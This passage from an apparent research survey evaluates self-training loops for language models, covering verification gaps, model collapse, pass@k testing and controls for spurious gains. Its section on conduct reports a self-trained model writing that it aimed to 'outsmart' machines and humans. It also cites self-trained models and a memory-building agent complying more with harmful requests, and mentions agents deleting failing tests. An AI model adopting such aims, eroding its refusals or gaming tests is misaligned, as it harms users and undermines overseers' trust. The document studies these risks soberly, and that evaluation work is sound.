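If that answer has a probability of 1% on every question, C is 100, and if the probability is one in a million, C is a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the starting model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. A method that deliberately explores can avoid this dependence if the models it chooses among share enough structure that one answer gives information about others. The starting model therefore restricts a loop more when the loop only samples than when it explores.

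The most likely answer can still be wrong, as it was in the voting runs that collapsed. The theory supports using self-training to improve answers where the model is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, but it gives no reason to expect self-training to produce new kinds of task or new facts.

### The gap between generating and checking

Whether a model's judgement is good enough to train on can be measured in advance. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap. In the simplest case, where the model accepts some of its answers and discards the rest, it is:

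gap = accuracy of the answers that the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then checks its answers and accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 60%, up from 40% overall, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the largest possible gain, 60 points, which gives one third. If the model accepted half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would teach it nothing about correctness.

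Song and colleagues identify three requirements for a round of self-improvement: the answers must vary in quality, the checks must be informative, and training must reproduce the accepted answers faithfully. The improvement is then at least the gap minus whatever training fails to reproduce. They measure the gap before any training because learning the answer format can also raise accuracy.

They sampled 128 answers to each question in two mathematics benchmarks and had the same model check each answer once. For the smallest models, with half a billion parameters, and for the older Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with almost every method of checking, although these models got some questions right. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, at least when the model reasoned about an answer before scoring it. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the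 size at which self-checking starts to work may have changed since.

The gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds of training, regardless of the model's size, and the answers became less varied. The invented example suggests why. After one round, 40% of the model's answers are still wrong, and they resemble the wrong answers that passed the check, so the same check is unlikely to catch them next time. R-Zero similarly made most of its gain in the first round. A closed loop that depends on this gap will use it up unless checking improves along with answering.

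The gap also depends on the type of question. Most models did not improve themselves on tasks that require retrieving information. This makes sense because a model that recalls a wrong fact checks it against the same memory, whereas each step of a calculation is easier to check than to find.

### Rare cases and model collapse

A closed loop can also lose information the model started with. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. They described a process they called model collapse, in which rare cases disappeared first and later models drifted away from the original data.

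Chance alone can cause the loss. Suppose 1% of a model's proofs use an unusual method, and the next model learns from 100 of those proofs. The probability that none of the 100 uses the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the new model reproduces only the methods in its training sample, the unusual method is then lost permanently. A sample of 10,000 proofs would almost certainly include it, but would still miss many methods that occur less than once in 10,000 proofs.

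Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reply that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. When they kept the original data and added each round's output to it, the models did not collapse. They also prove that, for a simple statistical model, keeping the data this way holds the error below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. In the example above, the unusual proof would remain in the training set. Shumailov and colleagues also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

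The reply also works for closed loops, since data saved from the start is not new information. Keeping that data preserves variety but adds none. R-Diverse similarly reuses tasks by having the solver practise on questions from earlier rounds.

Neither study used a reward to select what the next model learned from, so the results don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. A sound verifier keeps wrong answers out of the training data, which removes one source of drift. But it doesn't keep rare correct answers from disappearing, because it accepts another copy of the standard proof as readily as an unusual one. The remaining risk from model collapse is therefore a loss of variety in tasks and outputs, and a builder can counter much of it by storing old material.

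### Why a closed loop gains no outside facts

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about an outside fact. It uses mutual information, I(X; W), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about W.

Let W be the year a certain bridge opened. X is everything in the loop at the start, including the model's weights, the training code and any stored data or fixed checker. Y is the model after training.

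1. Suppose that eight years are equally likely before anyone consults the model. The uncertainty about W is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of eight.
2. Suppose that the starting weights rule out four of the years. Two bits of uncertainty remain, so I(X; W) = 1 bit.
3. Training computes Y from X and some random numbers, which decide the sampling. The random numbers have nothing to do with the bridge. To someone who already knows X, Y therefore reveals nothing more about the year: I(Y; W given X) = 0.
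4. The information that X and Y hold together is the same whichever one comes first: I(X; W) + I(Y; W given X) = I(Y; W) + I(X; W given Y).
5. The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. It follows that I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

The trained model has at most one bit of information about the year, no matter how long the loop runs or how many questions the model writes. It may still become more confident. If training reinforces one of the four remaining years until the model always gives that answer, the model will sound certain but have only a 25% chance of being right.

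Step 3 fails when outside information enters the loop, and very little is enough. A verifier that checks guesses against the real year and returns only "right" or "wrong" would let the model identify the year within three guesses, because three wrong guesses leave one year. Rewards can therefore carry facts into a model even when nobody shows it an answer. A document, a search result or a physical measurement can do the same.

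A related result concerns the length of descriptions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that computers sample using pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a short starting value called a seed. Given the seed, the whole loop is deterministic, so its final state can be described as "run this code on these weights for this many steps". That description is barely longer than the starting weights and the code, so by this measure, too, a year of training adds almost nothing.

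### Working out the consequences of rules

The inequality is correct, but a closed loop can still work out consequences that its starting material implies. The rules of chess, for example, determine which moves are best, so in the sense of information theory, someone who knows the rules already has all the information about the best moves. AlphaZero's training added nothing to that information, yet it produced far better play than the untrained network's. Axioms likewise determine which theorems follow from them. But a closed loop can't learn facts that its starting material leaves open. The rules of arithmetic don't determine when a bridge opened, so a loop that starts with only those rules can't learn the date.

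Some facts that seem new are consequences of what a model has already learned. Suppose a model has learned from one text that an engineer was born in 1850, and from another that her bridge opened in the year she turned 40. It may never have combined the two. Practice in combining facts could teach it to answer that the bridge opened in 1890. The inequality does not rule this out, because the weights already contained both premises.

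Finzi and colleagues argue that the usual measures miss this kind of gain because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure for observers with limits. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of some data:

total description = length of the program + bits needed to specify the data, given the program

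Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it measures how much structure an observer with that much computing power can extract. The other term, time-bounded entropy, measures the part that looks random to that observer. A string that repeats 01 has little of either, while a record of coin flips has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

A test of the idea used cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A language model received a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps.

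| Rule | What the rows do | What the language model learned | Apparent randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeat periodically | To predict them almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Look random | Nothing useful | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Form complex patterns that are partly predictable | More and more, as training continued | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short, and each dataset took the same amount of computation to produce, but only rule 54 gave the model much to learn. This supports the idea that running a simple process can create useful training data, but it also shows that the data's value depends mostly on which process someone picks. A proposer that generates endless rule-30 puzzles would pass any novelty test without teaching the solver anything.

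Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model will do better on any particular task. Epiplexity measures how much structure the model absorbs, which is a reason to reject the claim that closed loops have nothing left to learn, but it doesn't measure whether that structure is useful elsewhere. It also doesn't remove the limit on outside facts, because no amount of computing can recover, for example, a date that nothing in the loop determines.

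*Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation*, by Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), directly tests learning from rules. Its agent, Minimo, starts from a language model with random weights and receives only the axioms of one subject, such as propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It writes conjectures and searches for proofs of them. An untrained model would normally write nonsense, so the system allows only symbols that can come next in a valid statement of the formal language. The agent learns to write conjectures that it finds hard but can still prove. When a search fails, it can learn from other statements it proved along the way, much as Hindsight Experience Replay learns from missed goals.

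Over several rounds, Minimo generated harder theorems and got better at proving them. This is good evidence that a loop can start without any human mathematics beyond the axioms and improve both its tasks and its answers. But the theorems were elementary, and people supplied the axioms, the formal language and a checker that doesn't make mistakes. The experiment meets Schaul's feedback condition by design, so it provides little evidence about subjects where nobody can write such a checker.

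### A proof that needs three lemmas

Choosing easier tasks, such as a theorem's lemmas instead of the whole theorem, can give the policy a signal far more often. Suppose that a theorem requires three lemmas, and the policy proves each one in 10% of its attempts. If success on one doesn't affect the others, an attempt at the whole theorem succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A group of eight rollouts on the theorem then has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, compared with 57% for a group of eight on a single lemma.

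Suppose this practice raises the success rate on each lemma to 90%. The whole proof then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 73% of the time. For longer proofs the difference is much larger:

| Lemmas in the proof | Success when each lemma works 10% of the time | Success when each works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |

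At first, no realistic amount of sampling would find the ten-lemma proof, but after training the model finds it in about one of every three attempts. Neither the data-processing inequality nor the argument about support rules this out, because no fact entered from outside and the model gave the proof a nonzero probability from the start. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for some of the gains they did observe. In graph colouring, for example, a model may get individual choices right but rarely combine them into a complete solution until training makes it do so reliably.

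The example assumes a sound checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts 5% of failed proofs. If the policy proves a lemma 10% of the time, 100 attempts produce an average of 10 correct proofs and 4.5 failed ones that the checker accepts. Almost a third of the accepted proofs are then wrong, and training reinforces those too. If the model has to judge its own proofs, the error rate may be much higher.

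It also assumes a proposer that finds the right lemmas. The three lemmas may be most of the help a solver needs, and in real mathematics choosing them is often the hard part. A proposer that writes thousands of valid but irrelevant lemmas could use up the whole training budget without writing one of the three. Self-Guided Self-Play relied mostly on targets from human mathematics to guide its proposer.

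Finally, the policy has to prove each lemma often enough to learn from its successes, and skill on the lemmas has to carry over to the full proof. If the policy proves two lemmas in 90% of attempts but the third needs an idea it produces once in a million attempts, the whole proof succeeds less than once in a million. The loop would then have to break that lemma into easier steps as well, or find the idea while working on another problem.

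## Testing whether the model can do more than before

The ten-lemma proof became achievable because the example fixed every success rate in advance. With a real model, someone has to measure what it can do before and after training, and a single accuracy score doesn't show most of what changed. A model that solves 40% of problems on the first try instead of 10% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably give answers it used to give occasionally. A good test distinguishes these cases, then checks whether the self-generated tasks caused the gain and whether training changed the model's conduct.

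### Comparing many attempts as well as one

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A tester who draws exactly k answers learns only whether that group contained a success, which is a noisy measurement. It is better to draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 16 answers are correct and k is 4, 1,001 of the 1,820 possible groups contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. Using the observed success rate of 2/16 as p in 1 − (1 − p)⁴ would give 0.41, and this shortcut is too low on average. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

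An invented benchmark of two problems shows why k matters.

| Model | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | over 99% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. Models trained on checked answers beat their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually moved ahead when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

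Lists of the problems each model solved are more informative than the averages. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the untrained 7B model solved 23 at least once and the trained one solved 19, all among those 23. On a range of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that the untrained model hadn't and failed to solve four that it had. Testers should publish both lists, because a net score can fall even when the trained model solves new problems.

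The size of the loss depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 training steps, the starting model solves only about seven more problems than the trained model at k = 256, and models trained with three of the six algorithms tested matched or slightly beat it. After 450 steps, the gap is about 43 problems. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as random as the starting model's did not close the gap, so reduced randomness explains only part of it.

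Yue and colleagues also conclude that every reasoning path the trained model uses already exists in the starting model. Their evidence for this is weaker. They found that the starting model gives high probability to the trained model's answers, but they measured this on only two AIME problems, with 16 answers each.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, reports the opposite result for some tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. Gains were largest where the starting model was weak, such as on unfamiliar puzzles, and smallest where it was already strong, such as in mathematics. Liu, Diao and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments covered only one subject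 and stopped before the model had explored enough to improve in this way.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested the *ProRL* model, giving it thousands of attempts at some problems. Like the *ProRL* paper, they found problems that the model could newly solve, but they found more that it could no longer solve. The two papers are compatible, since long and varied training can help a model solve some new problems while making it unable to solve others.

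### Lucky answers

A large k also gives a model more chances to be right by accident. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such accidents inflate the starting model's scores. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning before it is also correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written working.)

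The comparison covered Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with the *DAPO* system. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained one. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the starting model's training data ended. There was little difference on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

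Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding final answers can improve the reasoning behind them. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, it gets a higher advantage on average. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so sound attempts get an average advantage of +0.7 and flawed ones get −0.7. The effect is slow and incomplete. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

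The weak point is the grading, which an 8-billion-parameter model did because no one could check hundreds of thousands of solutions by hand. It graded each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its grades on the hardest problems and found them fairly reliable, but the main result still depends on those grades and covers only one pair of models.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read solutions themselves. They took the GSM8K questions that each model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, but at least once. The starting model had a fully correct solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck also doesn't explain the coding results well, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. Lucky answers probably account for part of the starting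 models' strength on AIME, but little of it elsewhere. A tester can reduce the effect of luck by using tasks with answers that are hard to guess, or by reading every solution that reached the right answer on problems only one of the two models solved.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still presents evidence on both sides. The most careful recent comparison is *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026). They removed training problems that duplicated test problems, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and chose the final version without looking at the test benchmarks. They then sampled 512 answers from each model for each of 120 AIME problems.

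| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead disappears between 128 and 256 attempts. In the last column, the starting model writes the answer, but the program inserts the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, which is at about 4% of positions. This combination keeps nearly all of the gain on single attempts and solves more problems than the trained model with 256 attempts. Its lead over the starting model is less certain because the margin of error includes zero.

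The trained model had therefore learned choices that help on problems it no longer solves by itself, so its own pass@256 understates the value of what it learned. Zhang and colleagues add that this result does not prove that training created new solutions, because the combination is a third system and no finite number of attempts shows everything a model could write.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right after training. Before training, the model got them wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but it solved each one within 64 sampled attempts. Longer training did add a modest improvement in reasoning on top of a much larger improvement in format.

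Models have more clearly gained new abilities when training included outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond a model's limit. In each of three rounds, a teacher model supplied worked solutions for 20 of these problems before reinforcement learning began. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k. Both results fit the argument about closed loops, because the solutions contained information that the student model did not have.

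Reinforcement learning may also have more room to add new abilities when tasks involve tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that it expanded the range of problems a 7B agent could solve when one search had to build on the result of another, while imitation of expert attempts on the same data narrowed that range. Reinforcement learning made no difference on problems that needed no search. The study was small, with only 200 training problems and a searchable collection of only ten paragraphs.

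On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary training on checked mathematics answers mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Longer training on varied tasks, worked solutions from a stronger model, and multi-step tool use have each somewhat expanded the range of problems models can solve. As Wen and colleagues note, cost has limited most such studies to models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the largest systems.

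### Controls for a false gain

A rise in scores after self-play does not show that the self-written tasks taught the model anything. The clearest warning is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
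| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The same rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to work through problems by writing computer code, without running it. Answers containing code tended to be more accurate, and training raised their share from 65% to more than 90%, even when the reward was random.

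A random reward should have no effect on average, because it favours no kind of answer. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect it does have to GRPO's clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise to only 2.4% before clipping stops the update, while a token at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore limits increases in the probability of rare choices more than common ones, and the model shifts towards the choices it already makes most often.

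A developer who claims gains from self-play should repeat the run with random rewards and with format-only rewards, for the same number of steps and on at least two model families. If self-play raises the score by ten points and random rewards raise it by eight, the tasks account for at most a small part of the gain.

The starting model also needs a fair test. Zhang and colleagues forced theirs to begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model always did. This raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. Before crediting a training loop with an improvement, a tester should try several prompts on the untrained model and compare the trained model against the best result.

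Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, can also cause false gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in about 55% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in about 4%. The Qwen model's rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after it. It had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 questions in training, perhaps with their answers.

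Comparing a model before and after training doesn't remove this problem, because training can make a memorised answer easier to retrieve. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Accurate rewards improved the Qwen model's performance on these problems, but random rewards did not. Researchers can take the same two precautions with any self-play claim by running the completion test on every benchmark and basing the conclusion on problems that are newer than the starting model or freshly generated.

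The last control is to train the same starting model on human-written tasks with the same amount of compute. Matching only the number of training steps would give self-play more compute, because many of its rollouts never enter an update. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's published settings imply up to 1,920 rollouts per step: 192 to write tasks, 1,536 to estimate their difficulty and 192 to solve them. Only 384 of these contribute to the update. A GRPO run on human-written problems could use all 1,920, with eight attempts at each of 240 questions. A self-play run that scores higher after the same number of steps may therefore score lower when compute is matched. Human-written tasks also cost money to produce, so a fair report gives both that cost and the compute used.

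### Freezing one part at a time

When a proposer, a solver and an evaluator all change together, the training log provides little information about any of them. Yang and colleagues recommend separately evaluating what the policy can do, how faithful the feedback is, and how good the generated experience is. Freezing one part while the others continue to train helps separate their effects.

Training with a frozen proposer tests whether it matters that the tasks adapt as the model learns. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, rewarding the proposer made only a small difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the proposer and solver may interfere with each other. But the two roles share weights, so the proposer still changed as the solver trained. A cleaner test would use a separate, frozen copy of the starting model to write the tasks.

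For the solver, a tester can save a copy from each round and try the copies on one another's tasks. In this invented example, the log shows a solve rate of 50% in every round:

| Solver | Tasks from round 1 | Tasks from round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in round 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Saved in round 5 | 80% | 50% |

The solver has improved even though the score stays at 50%, since the later tasks are harder and the later solver does better than the earlier one on both sets. If all four scores were 50%, the loop would have changed only the wording of its tasks. This comparison requires correct answers for both sets of tasks. If the labels come from the solver's own votes, a higher score may only mean that its answers agree more often.

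A frozen evaluator doesn't change during training, but the policy can still learn to exploit its weaknesses. An independent check can detect this, for example by using tasks with known answers that are kept out of training. In each round, the tester uses these tasks to count how many wrong answers the evaluator accepts and, separately, how many right answers it rejects. The separate counts matter because even a few wrong acceptances can distort the rewards when the solver is rarely right. It also helps to plot the gap between the training reward and the independent score throughout training, because this gap widened in the self-consistency runs that collapsed.

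Variety needs its own measure. After sorting a sample of tasks by the method that solves them, a tester can calculate the effective number of types:

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

Each p is one type's share of the sample. Ten equally common types give 10. If one type makes up 91% of the tasks and nine others make up 1% each, the result is 1.2, although a simple count would still give 10.

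### Testing conduct as well as skill

None of these tests would show that a model that had become better at mathematics had also become more willing to help with a crime. Zhao and colleagues raised a related concern about their own system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The Llama-3.1-8B version occasionally wrote disturbing passages in its reasoning. In one, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this the "uh-oh moment" and listed the lack of a plan for managing such systems safely as a limitation of their work.

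The passage is weak evidence of a dangerous tendency. Zhao and colleagues report several instances but no rate, and they make no comparison with the untrained Llama model or with one trained on human-written problems. They also describe no harmful action. The reward may explain the wording, because a proposer gets a higher reward when the solver often fails, and "outsmarting" other machines may refer to the puzzle the model was writing. The observation is still a good reason to look for such passages systematically. If a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen reasoning texts and finds none, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

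*Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 paper by Shao, Ren and colleagues, reports broader measurements. The researchers gave standard sets of harmful requests to several models before and after self-training, including versions of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, and generally found the models less safe afterward. They also studied agents that change without updates to their weights. One coding agent refused nearly all harmful requests at first, but little more than half after it had built up a memory of its past work.

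This is better evidence than a single passage because it covers several systems and measures how often they comply with harmful requests. It shows that self-improvement can weaken safe behaviour without anyone intending it. It doesn't establish that self-written tasks caused this, since further training on harmless human-made data can also weaken a model's refusals. The tests also measure only compliance with harmful requests, which is a different problem from a model pursuing harmful aims of its own.

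A developer can fill much of the gap with little effort by giving the same harmful and harmless requests to the starting model, the self-trained model and the control trained on human-written tasks. Without the harmless requests, a model that refuses everything would look safe. A test with 500 harmful requests would easily detect a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, which is more than four times the standard error. Testing agents also requires tasks where they could cheat, for example by deleting a failing test, because a question-and-answer test can't show what a model does with tools.

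### The checklist applied to Absolute Zero

The claim to check is that the Absolute Zero Reasoner improves its reasoning with "zero data". The table uses the main published experiments.

| Check | Published evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inputs | A pretrained model, a Python interpreter, and task types and prompts that people designed | "Zero data" means no curated training problems |
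| Small and large k | One answer per problem, with the likeliest token at each step | Better single attempts; no evidence of wider reach |
| Random and format-only rewards | None in the main experiments | The share due to better formatting is unknown |
| Contamination | On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, the 7B coding model went from one correct answer to three out of 30, and the general model from one to four | The direction is encouraging, but the numbers are tiny |
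| A second model family | Llama gained 3.2 points | The method works beyond Qwen, with a smaller effect |
| Human-written tasks at equal cost | Comparisons with published models that had other budgets; on Llama, human-written problems gave 20.5% against 19.2% | No demonstrated advantage over human-written tasks |
| Frozen parts | The proposer's reward added 1.4 points in a single run, with shared weights | Weak support for training the proposer |
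| Independent check of rewards | The interpreter computes every answer | Strong; the solver's reward can't drift with the model |
| Conduct | Disturbing passages without a rate; lower safety scores in *Your Agent May Misevolve* | A reason to test before release |

The most informative missing test is also one of the least compute-intensive. It requires 256 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems from one model before training, and another 256 to each after training. That is 15,360 answers in total, about as many rollouts as eight steps of the original training.
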